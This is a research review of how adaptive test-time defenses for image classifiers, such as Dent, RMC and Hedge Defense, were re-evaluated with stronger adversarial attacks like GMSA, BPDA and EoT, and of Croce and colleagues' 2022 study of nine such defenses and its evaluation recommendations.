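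Dent's gains grew with the number of steps. The Carmon model went from 59.5% without Dent to 68.3% at 20 steps, 74.7% at 30 and 76.1% at 40. More steps also take more computation, because each needs a forward and a backward pass. Ten steps took 25.9 times as many operations as the static model. On a ResNet-50, a larger network, one step multiplied the computation by 3.4 and 30 steps by 75.9. Dent+ needs about the same computation per step, so its six steps take roughly 15 times as much as the static model.

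Wang and colleagues defended Dent's extra computation by saying that the computation needed for defense scales with the computation needed for attack. This is true if the attacker runs Dent at every step of the attack. But an attacker who works on the base model alone never runs Dent, while the defender has to run it for every prediction, including those on clean images.

### How the first evaluation attacked Dent

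For their main results, Wang and colleagues treated Dent as part of the classifier and ran AutoAttack on the whole. Each time AutoAttack submitted a perturbed batch, Dent adapted to it, and AutoAttack used the gradient of the resulting predictions. The code sketch in their paper makes the updates with ordinary optimizer steps, which PyTorch, the software library it uses, does not differentiate through. Write $\phi(x)$ for the scales and shifts that Dent reaches on input $x$. The true gradient of the attack's loss has two parts:

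$$\frac{d}{dx}L\big(f(x;\phi(x)),y\big) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} + \Big(\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi}.$$

AutoAttack received only the part of the gradient that treats the adapted weights as constants, not the part that describes how a change in the image changes the weights. Each attack step therefore targeted a model that Dent replaced as soon as the image changed, which is what Wang and colleagues meant by a "stale" gradient.

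The Dent paper argues for three reasons that the defense does not rely on obfuscated gradients. The update keeps the network differentiable, it involves no randomness, and it helps after a single step, so vanishing gradients in a long computation cannot explain the result. These reasons address the three causes of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues had described. They don't cover a gradient that is smooth, deterministic and easy to compute but leaves out half of the formula.

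Wang and colleagues also designed two defense-aware attacks. The first, "denying updates", runs AutoAttack on the base model while Dent is switched off, then submits the finished images to Dent. The hope is that the perturbation will be too strong for Dent to recover from. They tried it on a normally trained model and an adversarially trained one:

| Attack | Normal training, budget 1.5/255 | Adversarial training, budget 8/255 |
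|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the base model, tested on the base model | 11.6% | 42.0% |
| AutoAttack on the base model, tested on Dent | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| AutoAttack on Dent, tested on Dent | 21.2% | 50.4% |

They concluded that Dent withstood the attack and that having the last move remained an advantage. On the normally trained model, the transferred images were indeed nearly harmless. The right-hand column is more troubling, because an attack made without reference to Dent did slightly better than one run against Dent itself. The difference was larger with the $\ell_2$ budget, where accuracy was 50.2% against 53.0%. This pattern is one of the warning signs of misleading gradients.

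The second attack tries to limit how much Dent adapts by mixing adversarial and clean images in the same batch, so that the batch statistics look normal. In the most extreme version, one adversarial image shares a batch with 15 clean ones. Dent still did better than adversarial training alone within ten steps. Wang and colleagues suggested that the clean images already have confident predictions, so the one uncertain adversarial image determines the update.

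A further test gave AutoAttack a larger computing budget. Accuracy under attack fell from 45.4% to 38.3% for the normally trained model with Dent, and from 50.4% to 48.0% for an adversarially trained one. Wang and colleagues judged these figures close enough to the originals that the standard version of AutoAttack was sufficient.

### Attacking the rule that produces the model

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021; ICLR 2022) re-evaluated Dent+ and other defenses that learn from test inputs. It builds on a game that Chen and colleagues set up in June 2021, in which the attacker knows the adaptation rule and perturbs a batch before the defender applies the rule.

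Let $U$ be the perturbed batch, $\Gamma(U)$ the model that the defense produces from it, $L_d$ the loss that the defense minimizes and $L_a$ the attacker's loss on the correct labels. The attacker wants

$$\max_U\; L_a\big(F^*, U\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad F^* \in \arg\min_F L_d(F, U).$$

This is a bilevel optimization problem, since one optimization contains another. The batch $U$ appears twice, as the input the model has to misclassify and as the data used to update the model.

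The fixed-point attack, the simpler method from June 2021, alternates between attacking the current model and letting the defense adapt. It can fail by cycling between the same batches. Suppose one batch fools model A but causes the defense to switch to model B, while a second batch fools B but causes a switch back to A. The attack keeps alternating between the two batches, and neither fools the model that the defense produces in response to it.

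The Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA) avoids this by attacking all the models collected so far at once. In the example it would look for a batch that fools both A and B, which then works whichever of the two the defense produces. More formally, it replaces the original problem with

$$\max_U \;\min_{\bar U \text{ near } U}\; L_a\big(\Gamma(\bar U), U\big),$$

where $\bar U$ stands for batches similar to $U$. A solution has to fool every model that the defense might learn from a similar batch. GMSA approximates this set by the models from earlier rounds, and one version maximizes the average loss over them (GMSA-AVG), while another maximizes the lowest loss (GMSA-MIN). It requires no gradient through the adaptation.

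GMSA-AVG was much more effective than simpler attacks against one defense that Chen and colleagues built as a test case. The defense trains a new network on the labelled training images and the unlabelled test batch together, and pushes the network's internal features to be similar for both. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66.6% under AutoAttack transferred from a static model, 60.5% under transferred PGD and 54.0% under the fixed-point attack. GMSA-AVG reduced it to 5.5%, so an evaluation that ended with the fixed-point attack would have wrongly found the defense robust.

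### Why plain PGD was enough against Dent

Attacking Dent+ required none of this. Chen and colleagues followed the original settings and used seven adversarially trained models from RobustBench as base models. They attacked each one with ordinary PGD and sent the resulting images to Dent+. Their only unusual step was to look for confident mistakes. They ran PGD 14 times on each image, five times towards any wrong class from different random starts and once towards each of the nine wrong classes. Of the 14 results, they kept the one to which the base model assigned a wrong class with the highest probability.

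| Base model | Static, AutoAttack | AutoAttack run on Dent+ | AutoAttack on base, sent to Dent+ | PGD on base, sent to Dent+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 57.3% | 80.1% | 61.7% | 58.4% |
| Hendrycks | 51.8% | 77.2% | 58.4% | 54.2% |
| Wong | 42.4% | 69.7% | 48.9% | 44.1% |
| Ding | 39.7% | 62.8% | 44.8% | 39.9% |

(Chen and colleagues used 1,000 test images, which probably explains why the Carmon model's static figure is 57.3% here and 59.5% in the original paper.)

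The second column of figures reproduces the claimed improvement. The Carmon model appears to gain 22.8 points when AutoAttack is run on Dent+. Its gain is 1.1 points under transferred PGD, and the gains for all seven models under that attack range from 0.2 to 2.4 points. The fixed-point attack and GMSA lowered the Ding model's accuracy by at most another 0.8 points, to just below its static accuracy, and hardly changed the accuracy of the other models.

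Three of the columns for Dent+ describe the same defense, so the differences between them come only from the attacks. The third uses a method that Wang and colleagues had already tried in their "denying updates" attack. With that method, Dent+ still has an apparent gain of 4.4 to 7.7 points across the seven models, but replacing AutoAttack's images with ones the models misclassify more confidently removes most of that gain.

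A likely reason is that Dent's effect depends on how confident the model already is. AutoAttack succeeds once the model misclassifies an image, and one of its components searches for the smallest change that causes this, so some of its images end up barely across the boundary. If the wrong class has a probability of 0.51 and the right one 0.49, the lead $z$ is only 0.04, and almost any change to the model may reverse it, even one made without information about the right answer. At 0.9 against 0.1 the lead is 2.2, about 55 times as large, and lowering the entropy tends to increase it. In addition, when AutoAttack cannot break the base model on an image, it submits the clean original, which is an easy case for Dent+, whereas PGD always submits a perturbed image.

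The second reason is that Dent+ stays close to its starting point. It begins from the public base model each time, changes only the scales and shifts, and takes six small steps. The adapted model still resembles the base model, and adversarial examples transfer well between similar robust models, so the attacker can ignore the missing part of the gradient. The small changes also explain why GMSA helped little, since the models it collects are all nearly the same.

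Dent+ may still improve accuracy under attack by a point or two. However, the table compares AutoAttack on the static models with a less varied attack on Dent+, so part of the remaining difference may again come from the attack. With 1,000 images, each accuracy near 50% also has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Chen and colleagues did not test Dent on normally trained models, so their results don't show how much it helps there. Wang and colleagues had found that transferred images did little harm to those models with Dent.

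### RMC, and retraining with fresh randomness

Chen and colleagues also tested runtime masking and cleansing (RMC), which Wu, Yuan and Wu had proposed in 2020. RMC stores many training images and adversarial versions of them. When a test image arrives, RMC finds the 1,024 stored images with the most similar internal features, trains the model further on those, and then classifies the test image. Unlike Dent, RMC trains on labeled data, and it carries its updated weights over to the next image.

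RMC's designers tested two attacks, one on the original base model and one on the model left over from the previous image. Neither accounts for what RMC will do with the new image. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, RMC kept 71.7% accuracy under PGD transferred from the base model. GMSA-MIN reduced this to 39.6%, below the 44.3% that the base model has without RMC. The fixed-point attack alone reduced it to 40.8%. With a normally trained base model, accuracy fell from 94.2% under transferred AutoAttack to 8.0% under GMSA-AVG. Chen and colleagues hid the defense's random choices and stored state from the attacker, so a better-informed attacker might lower accuracy further. Five repetitions with different images gave similar results.

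One test-time defense did hold up in Chen and colleagues' tests. In this defense, which they call transductive adversarial training, the defender waits until the batch arrives and then adversarially trains a new network from a new random initialization. The attacker knows the procedure but not the random numbers. To simulate this, the researchers gave the attacker ten networks trained in the same way and used GMSA to try to fool all of them at once.

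| Attack on the retrained CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack, transferred | 72.1% |
| PGD, transferred | 59.1% |
| Fixed-point attack | 58.6% |
| GMSA-MIN | 57.8% |
| GMSA-AVG | 54.1% |

Ordinary adversarial training with the same kind of network gave 45.3%, so Dent gained 8.8 points against the best attack. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, robust accuracy rose from 86.6% to 94.3%.

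Chen and colleagues called the result somewhat surprising, but earlier work explains it. Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD does much less damage when the attacker computes it on an independently trained copy of a robust network. Retraining for every batch means the attacker always has to use such copies. This protects the defender only while the new weights are secret, and the attacker may be able to study the network if, for instance, the defender uses it for more than one batch. The defender also has to complete an entire adversarial training run (110 passes through the training set in this experiment) before answering. The 54.1% figure is also only an upper bound. GMSA-AVG with ten networks lowered accuracy by 5 points more than a transfer attack from one, and more networks might lower it further.

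### Choosing the order of the images

Wang and colleagues listed Dent's need for batches among its limitations, but argued that large services already process images in batches for efficiency. They also found that versions using test-time statistics lose accuracy quickly when a batch has fewer than ten images. Unlike a static model, Dent can give an image a different answer depending on the other images in the batch, so an attacker could try to change the answer by controlling those images.

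Chen and colleagues tested the simplest form of that control, choosing the order in which images arrive. In the tests described so far, the attacker perturbed each batch and sent it in its natural order. In what they call the adversarially ordered game, the attacker collects up to 256 images, perturbs them as before, sorts them by class label and then sends them in batches. With ten equally common classes and batches of 128, each batch contains images from about half the classes.

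For the Carmon model, the accuracy of Dent+ fell from 58.4% to 51.8%, which is 5.5 points worse than using no defense. All seven models fell 2.3 to 7.6 points below their static accuracy.

The balance term in the Dent+ objective probably explains this. Imagine a batch of two images from the same class, in a problem with two classes, and suppose the model correctly gives both a probability of 0.9. The two entropies add up to 0.65. The class totals are 1.8 and 0.2, so the balance term is

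$$1.8\log 1.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 = 0.74,$$

and the objective comes to 1.39. Now suppose one prediction flips to 0.9 for the wrong class. The entropies are unchanged, but the class totals are now 1 and 1, the balance term is zero and the objective falls to 0.65. Dent+ prefers the batch with a mistake in it. In a random batch of 128 images the classes are roughly balanced, so the assumption does no harm. Sorting by label makes it false.

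How much this matters depends on who fills the batches. Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could perturb the images in a fixed test set but not select them. Sorting keeps the same images but requires the attacker to control entire batches. That is realistic when a single user submits everything, and less so when a public service mixes requests from many people.

### Attacking other people's images

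In 2023 Wu, Jia and colleagues showed that in a mixed service, an attacker who controls some of the images in a batch can change a test-time-adapted model's predictions on the rest, even if those are clean. According to Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, that first targeted attack assumed the attacker knew a lot, including having access to the model and to the victims' images. Later attacks required less knowledge.

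The attacker's image affects the victim's through the batch's normalization statistics. For example, a batch of four images might have activations of 3, 1, 2 and 2 in some channel, where the first belongs to the victim and the last to the attacker. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation 0.71, so the layer normalizes the victim's value to 1.41. If the attacker alters the last image to raise its activation to 6, the mean rises to 3 and the victim's normalized value drops to 0. The rest of the network then receives a different input, even though the victim's image hasn't changed. The attacker can use gradients to choose these shifts in many channels at once.

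Nguyen and Nguyen wanted an attack that would be hard to notice. Earlier attacks pushed whole classes of images towards one label, which suddenly became very common. Theirs was meant to affect only images with a particular trigger, such as a small patch in each corner or a faint wave pattern. The attacker has a copy of the original model but doesn't know which adaptation method the service uses and never sees other users' images.

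The attacker prepares the attack using their own images. In each of 500 rounds, they randomly split the images into stand-ins for victims, which carry the trigger, stand-ins for bystanders, and helpers. They then adjust the perturbations on the helpers so that the model assigns the target label to the victims and keeps its predictions for the bystanders roughly the same. These two aims almost always conflict, so the method prioritizes the first.

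Nguyen and Nguyen tested five adaptation methods on artificially corrupted photographs. Against Tent, the share of triggered images that received the target label rose as follows:

| Dataset | Trigger | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Wave pattern | 2.9% | 89.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Patch | 2.8% | 79.3% |
| Corrupted ImageNet | Wave pattern | 0.0% | 96.8% |
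| Corrupted ImageNet | Patch | 0.1% | 92.3% |

The conditions favored the attacker, who supplied half the images in each batch of 200 and had a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. Nguyen and Nguyen did not test Dent, but basic Dent shares Tent's objective and can use the same batch statistics. Resetting the weights after each batch would not prevent this attack, which works within a single batch. Discarding uncertain images doesn't help either, because the attacker's images had lower entropy than the harmless ones. Replacing the batch mean with a median, a defense designed for this situation, still left the attack's success rate at about 80%. Slowly averaging the model's weights over time reduced the rate to about 13%, but it rose to about 41% when the attacker added blurred, cropped and flipped versions of the images.

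When a model keeps its updates, as Tent does, attacked images can also affect later batches. Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, measured accuracy on a stream of images in which an attacker had replaced some with adversarial images prepared on a separate model. They used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and trained the model on three of the styles and tested it on the fourth. Their figures are averages over the four styles.

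| Share of images attacked | No adaptation | Tent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.1% | 85.4% |
| 50% | 58.6% | 53.1% |
| 100% | 37.6% | 27.8% |

Adaptation raised accuracy by about 5 points on the clean stream and lowered it by about 10 on the fully attacked one. If attacked and clean images had no influence on each other, accuracy in the middle row, where 50% of images are attacked, should be about halfway between the other two rows. Without adaptation, it is within 0.3 points of halfway. With Tent, it is 3.5 points below halfway, which suggests that mixing the two kinds of images lowers accuracy overall, although accuracy over the whole stream can't show which images are affected.

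Koziak and Guo proposed a remedy called SAFER, which makes four randomly altered copies of each image, always including some blurring or a similar filter. Of the original and its four copies, it drops the version that agrees least with the others, then adapts to a weighted average of the remaining predictions. Tent with SAFER kept 79.8% accuracy on the fully attacked stream. Compressing every image as a JPEG gave 75.8%, so most of the improvement does not depend on SAFER.

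These attacks came from a separate model and did not account for SAFER. Koziak and Guo also tried a defense-aware attack on the paintings, averaging gradients over SAFER's random alterations (EoT). Accuracy fell from about 73% to between 13% and 18% when the attack used one random draw per step, and to 6% or 7% when it used eight. SAFER thus withstood the transfer attack but failed under the direct one, whereas Dent+ had looked strong when AutoAttack ran on it directly and weak under a transfer attack.

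## The 2022 study of nine defenses

Dent was one of many adaptive defenses that researchers proposed in 2020 and 2021. For most of the others, the only evidence of robustness came from their designers. Francesco Croce and five colleagues set out to test a representative variety of recent adaptive defenses for image classification, and released their results in February 2022. Croce and Matthias Hein, another member of the team, had written AutoAttack, and a third member, Evan Shelhamer, had helped design Dent. The study mentions Dent only in a list of defenses that the team did not evaluate.

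### The defenses and their components

Six of the nine defenses had appeared at major machine-learning or computer-vision conferences, one at a workshop, and two as preprints. The study's definition of an adaptive defense excludes methods that only add random noise or average over random crops, because they do the same thing to every image.

Two of the nine adapt the model. Kang and colleagues pass the network's features through a differential equation meant to pull disturbed features back to stable points, and Chen, Li and Zhang add corrections to the activations layer by layer. The other seven purify the input:

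- Shi and colleagues change the image until the network does better on a label-free task such as predicting rotation.
- Mao and colleagues do the same with a contrastive task, in which a network has to recognize altered views of the same image.
- Hwang and colleagues and Qian and colleagues each use an extra network trained to tell clean images from attacked ones.
- Yoon and colleagues use a generative model that has learned to remove noise.
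- Alfarra and colleagues push the image in the direction that makes the classifier more confident of its first answer.
- Wu and colleagues push it in the direction that raises the loss for all classes at once.

Croce and colleagues describe these designs as combinations of four building blocks:

- **Iterative algorithms** update the image or the model repeatedly at test time, usually by gradient descent.
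- **Auxiliary networks** are extra networks beside the classifier. They may supply the loss that the defense minimizes, compute the update directly, or generate a replacement image.
- **Randomization** can be explicit, as when a defense adds noise, or implicit, as when the result depends on which other images happen to be in the batch.
- **External data** are additional images that the defense consults while predicting, so that its answer doesn't depend on the test image alone.

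Each of these components creates a different problem for an attacker. A long loop makes gradients hard to compute, and randomness makes them noisy. The attacker must also include any auxiliary network in their copy of the defense, or the attack will target the wrong function. Croce and colleagues found no single attack that worked on all nine defenses, so they chose a combination for each based on its components.

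The study assumes the white-box attacker described earlier. The team also measured each base model's robust accuracy without the defense. A robust accuracy of 60% with the defense would be a large improvement over a base model with 40%, but worse than a base model with 63%.

### Results

The table gives Croce and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 except where noted. The last column names the attack that produced the re-evaluated figure.

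| Defense | Reported | Re-evaluated | Base model | Inference time | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× | Transferred APGD |
| Chen, Li and Zhang (budget 2/255) | 34.5%* | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× | APGD with BPDA |
| Wu | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× | Transfer, and APGD with BPDA and EoT |
| Alfarra | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× | RayS |
| Shi | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× | APGD with BPDA |
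| Qian | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× | APGD |
| Hwang | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× | APGD with BPDA |
| Mao (batch size 50) | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× | APGD with EoT |
| Yoon | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× | APGD with EoT |

Croce and colleagues tested Chen, Li and Zhang's defense with a budget only a quarter of the usual size. The figure marked with an asterisk is the 34.5% they got when they tried to reproduce the designers' published result of about 50%, before they used a stronger attack. To save computation, they ran Mao and colleagues' defense with a batch size of 50 instead of the original 512. If the defense works better with larger batches, the 58.4% may understate its robustness slightly.

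The results depend mostly on the base model. Five of the defenses (Kang, Wu, Alfarra, Hwang and Mao) start from a model with at least 49% robust accuracy. Their reported accuracies are 2.7 to 12.6 points above the base models' figures in the table. After re-evaluation, one defense matches its base model and the other four are 1.0 to 5.5 points below theirs.

The remaining four defenses start from models with little or no robustness, and adaptation improves all of them. Three gain between 3.7 and 5.6 points. Yoon and colleagues' defense raises a model with no robustness to 33.7%, by far the largest gain in the study, but that is still about 16 points below what the weakest of the five robust base models achieves without adaptation. Adversarial training was therefore the better option for someone choosing a classifier, and it doesn't slow down predictions.

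Whether adaptation makes robust models worse is less certain. With only 1,000 test images, drops of one or two points could be noise, though Hwang's 5.5 points are harder to explain that way. Both columns are also upper bounds, and a better attack could lower either. The bounds on the base models are probably tighter, because researchers have attacked static, adversarially trained models for years, whereas the attacks on the nine defenses were new. Looser bounds would make the defenses look better than they are, which strengthens the conclusion that none of the five gained anything significant.

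### When the attack submits unattacked images

The same measurement error affected evaluations of several of the nine defenses. It occurs when an evaluator runs AutoAttack on the base model and then tests the adaptive defense on the images it returns. Many of those images contain no adversarial perturbation, so the test is not the ordinary transfer attack it appears to be.

AutoAttack searches for a perturbation that makes a model misclassify an image. It returns the original image if the model already misclassifies it or if every attack fails. This is harmless with a static model, because the evaluator only needs to know how many images the attack succeeded on, but it becomes a problem when the evaluator reuses the returned images on a different model.

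Suppose the base model has 88% accuracy on clean images and 60% under AutoAttack. Out of 100 images:

- 12 are wrong from the start, and AutoAttack returns them unchanged.
- 60 survive every attack, and AutoAttack returns them unchanged too.
- 28 are right at first and wrong after the attack. These are the only ones that carry a perturbation.

So 72% of the images in the supposed attack are clean. In general, if $c$ is the base model's clean accuracy and $r$ its robust accuracy, the clean share is

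$$(1-c) + r = 1-(c-r).$$

The share of clean images is largest for the most robust base models. For a model with 95% clean accuracy and no robustness, only 5% of the images would be clean.

The error almost guarantees an apparent gain. The 60 surviving images are clean ones that the base model classifies correctly, and an adaptive defense that does little harm to clean images will get nearly all of them right. Its measured accuracy therefore starts at about 60%, and each of the other 40 images that it happens to correct raises the figure. Here is an example with invented results for the defense:

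| Group of images | Number | Correct, using AutoAttack's images | Correct, if every image is perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong from the start | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Broken by the attack | 28 | 7 | 2 |
| Not broken | 60 | 59 | 54 |
| Total | 100 | 67 | 56 |

On AutoAttack's images, the defense seems to gain 7 points over the base model. In the last column, the attacker submits the most damaging perturbation found for each image, whether or not it fooled the base model, and the defense is 4 points worse than the base model. The second and third groups each account for 5 points of this 11-point difference. In the third group, a perturbation that almost fooled the base model may succeed once the defense has changed the weights or the input, but the first evaluation doesn't include such perturbations.

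A simple remedy is for the attack to return the perturbed image with the highest loss for every input, including those the base model already misclassifies before any perturbation. The transferred PGD attack on Dent+ did roughly this.

### Six recommendations

Croce and colleagues add their advice to a general checklist for evaluating defenses that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. The additions deal with problems specific to optimization at test time.

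1. **Transfer attacks from the base model to the defense.** This requires no gradient through the adaptation, so it is cheap and still works when the loop is too awkward to differentiate. Transferred APGD gave the lowest accuracy for Kang's defense and contributed to the result for Wu's.

2. **Attack the complete defense with gradients wherever possible.** A transfer attack can't find weaknesses that the adaptation itself introduces. Designers of adaptive defenses have often treated the loop as too deep to differentiate, but Croce and colleagues point out that current software such as JAX and PyTorch makes these gradients easy to compute. They advise using more iterations, several loss functions and several restarts, since the loss of an adaptive defense can be harder to climb than that of a static model. Against Qian's defense, APGD on the whole system was enough to cut accuracy from the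 reported 65.1% to 12.6%.

3. **Use BPDA for steps that have no usable gradient.** Without a substitute for such a step, a gradient attack has nothing to follow. The substitute can be the identity or a more elaborate function. BPDA was part of the attack on four of the nine defenses.

4. **Average over randomness with EoT.** Implicit randomness can misdirect an attack step just as added noise can, and it is easier to overlook because no line of the defense's code adds it. Three of the nine results relied on EoT.

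5. **Run attacks that use no gradients.** Misleading gradients can't affect score-based and decision-based attacks. The best example is Alfarra's defense. RayS brought its accuracy down from 79.2% to 66.6%, exactly that of the base model.

6. **Treat AutoAttack as a baseline.** Croce and Hein designed it for static models. A low accuracy under AutoAttack still refutes a claim of robustness, but a high one is weak evidence when the model adapts. A copy of the tool's documentation at Ecosyste.ms shows that its developers added automatic warnings about unsuitable cases in September 2021. Several of the nine defenses were already out by then.

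Following these recommendations takes much more judgement than running a standard test. The evaluator has to decide which parts of a defense to differentiate and which to approximate, and a poor choice produces a falsely high accuracy with no warning.

### How far the results reach

The study covers only image classification, and most of its figures come from 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. That sample is large enough to show that a defense's accuracy under attack is below 13% rather than the claimed 65%, but too small to settle a difference of one or two percentage points. The sample was small because a defense can take hundreds of times as long to run as an ordinary classifier, so attacking it on many images requires a lot of computation.

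The evaluators had to reimplement one of the nine defenses. A reimplementation can differ from the original in details that affect robustness, so a poor result for this defense is weaker evidence than a result on the designers' own code. The evaluators thank the defenses' designers in the acknowledgements for answering questions.

Nine case studies can't show that every adaptive defense will fail. Croce and colleagues chose a variety of designs, so the failures don't all come from one idea, but every design relies on an auxiliary loss that an attacker can study in advance. The researchers wrote that their results "do not challenge the whole idea" of adaptive defenses, which they still considered a promising direction.

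### What the evaluated groups published next

None of the nine groups seems to have published a rebuttal, but two released follow-up papers in 2022 with results relevant to the study.

Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, extended their method of correcting activations and tested it mainly against an attacker who has the classifier but doesn't know about the corrections. They call this the oblivious setting and note that an earlier competition on adversarial defenses used it. An appendix gives results for a fully informed attacker. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, with a budget of 8/255:

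| Base model | No correction | Corrected, oblivious attacker | Corrected, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 48.7% | 66.6% | 48.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 49.3% | 65.5% | 50.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 48.7% | 65.2% | 49.0% |

The gain is 16 to 18 points against the oblivious attacker and less than one point against the informed one. For the informed attacker, Chen, Li and Zhang used a different version of the defense, with a simpler correcting network trained on attacked images, and they expect a more powerful network to do better. The pattern still matches the one in Croce and colleagues' study, and this time the defense's own designers measured it.

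Chen, Li and Zhang regard the informed attacker as a worst case because they think a company wouldn't publish its correction method. This is a disagreement about which attacker matters, and one can't resolve it from the numbers. Secrecy may well protect a deployed system for a while, but the protection is hard to measure because it depends on how long the method stays secret and how much an attacker can guess. Owners of static models can also use secrecy, by keeping their weights private.

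Mao's group instead adopted one of the evaluators' attacks. *Robust Perception through Equivariance* (2022) cites the study as a source for its BPDA attack and applies the attack to the group's earlier contrastive defense and to a new one. The new defense relies on equivariance, which means that flipping or resizing an image should flip or resize the network's internal feature map in the same way. Attacks tend to disturb this property, so the defense changes the image until the property holds again. The defense checks every position in the feature map, which gives it thousands of constraints to satisfy instead of one.

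The researchers tested both defenses on an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier. They included a simple control that only adds random noise to the image:

| Defense | Clean images | PGD | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| Random noise | 49.4% | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| Earlier contrastive defense | 49.2% | 29.3% | 28.8% |
| New equivariance defense | 49.3% | 32.2% | 30.4% |

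The earlier contrastive defense gains 2.3 points under BPDA but loses 2.3 on clean images. Random noise alone accounts for as much as 1.5 points of the gain. The new defense gains 3.9 points under BPDA and loses 2.2 on clean images. *Robust Perception through Equivariance* uses a 2% sample of the data. If that means 1,000 of the 50,000 images in the usual ImageNet test set, each accuracy under attack has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the difference between the contrastive defense and random noise could be due to chance.

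The group also used its own defense-aware attack, designed to fool the classifier while keeping the image equivariant, which would leave the defense little to repair. The researchers argue that effort spent on equivariance weakens the attack on the classifier, while ignoring equivariance leaves a disturbance that the defense can undo. On ImageNet, their attack gave exactly the same accuracy as plain PGD for every defense they tested. BPDA was more effective against the new defense, lowering its accuracy by a further 1.8 points. It used the identity as its substitute gradient, a version that Croce and colleagues consider weak against purifiers with many iterations. The new defense also adds noise during its search, so an attack that averaged over the noise might reduce the remaining gain further.

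## Five defenses added to adversarially trained models

Adding a defense to an adversarially trained model is riskier than adding one to an ordinary model, because it can reduce the robustness the base model already has. Croce and colleagues tested five such combinations. For four of them, the designers had relied wholly or partly on transfer attacks from the base model. For the fifth, Anti-Adversary, the designers attacked the complete defense but left out the transfer attack, which would have removed the defense's gain in robustness.

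### Hedge Defense: raising the loss for every class

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, started from the observation that adding a little random noise to an adversarial image sometimes makes an adversarially trained model classify it correctly again. On one such model, noise cut the success rate of the Square attack from 40.6% to 32.2%. PGD's success rate generally fell by less than 4 points. Square stops as soon as it succeeds, so many of its images are only just misclassified.

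Hedge Defense replaces the random noise with a perturbation computed for each image. Write $x'$ for the submitted image, $L$ for the cross-entropy loss and $C$ for the number of classes. The defense looks for

$$\max_{\|x''-x'\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon_d}\; \sum_{c=1}^{C} L\big(f(x''),c\big),$$

where $\varepsilon_d$ is the defender's own budget, set to the attacker's 8/255. At inference it works like PGD with a different loss:

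1. Add random noise of up to 8 levels to every colour value.
2. Compute the gradient of the summed loss.
3. Move every value by 4 levels in the direction that raises the sum, and pull back any value that is now more than 8 levels from the submitted image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 20 updates, then classify the result.

The defense raises the loss for every class, including the correct one. Wu and colleagues argued that this can still help because adversarial training makes the loss flatter for the correct class than for the others, so steps of equal size raise the loss more for the wrong classes. They named the defense by comparing it to a hedge fund, which holds opposing investments.

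The gradient shows what a step does. If $s_k$ is the score of class $k$ and $p_k$ its probability,

$$\nabla \sum_{c} L = C\sum_{k}\Big(p_k-\frac{1}{C}\Big)\nabla s_k .$$

With ten classes, a step raises the scores of classes whose probability exceeds 10% and lowers the rest. Suppose an attack has left the wrong class at 50% and the correct one at 40%. The defense pushes both scores up, with weights of 4 and 3, so the correct class overtakes the wrong one only if its score responds more strongly. With two classes, the weights are equal and opposite, so a small step can only enlarge the lead, as in Dent.

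Wu and colleagues also explained the method with a one-dimensional model. Suppose positive images lie to the right of 0 and negative ones to the left, but the trained classifier has wrongly put its boundary at 0.3. An attacker with a budget of 1 moves a positive image from 1.2 to 0.2, so the classifier labels it negative. In this model, the wrong class's score changes faster with position than the correct class's score, and the class with the faster-changing score switches at 0, not at 0.3. At 0.2, the slopes are therefore still those of a positive image. Hedge Defense uses these slopes to move the image back to 1.2, where the classifier labels it correctly.

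So the method works if the slopes contain correct information that the prediction has lost. Wu and colleagues measured the slopes on real images and found that they generally fitted the theory when the defense corrected a mistake and contradicted it when the defense caused one. But the attacks that produced these images did not take the defense into account, and an attacker who does can search for images with misleading slopes.

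The main claim was that accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 66.2% to 72.7% for the best model available at the time. When Wu and colleagues counted an image as broken if any of nine attacks succeeded, the gain shrank to 2.5 points, from 66.1% to 68.6%. They computed all these attacks on the base model alone. They argued that a defense should never interfere with the attacking stage, because including it made the attacks much less effective. But a white-box evaluation must let the attacker include the defense or leave it out, whichever does more damage.

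An appendix reports one attack on the complete system, a BPDA attack with the identity as the substitute. On the Carmon model, it reduced accuracy only from 66.4% to 65.8%, compared with 63.2% for the base model under ordinary PGD. But the attack used a single random start of the defense at each step, so its gradients were noisy.

Croce and colleagues reimplemented the defense from the paper's description because its designers had not released their code, and checked that their version gave similar results under the original kind of attack. They then ran APGD on the whole system with BPDA, adding the missing average over random starts. They used four starts and targeted five wrong classes in turn. To save time, they ran the defense for only 5 steps while computing the perturbations, then for all 20 in the test.

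| Base model | Static | With defense, attack on the base model | With defense, attack on a 5-step copy | With defense, both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| Carmon | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.6% | 59.2% |
| Andriushchenko | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.8% | 45.2% |

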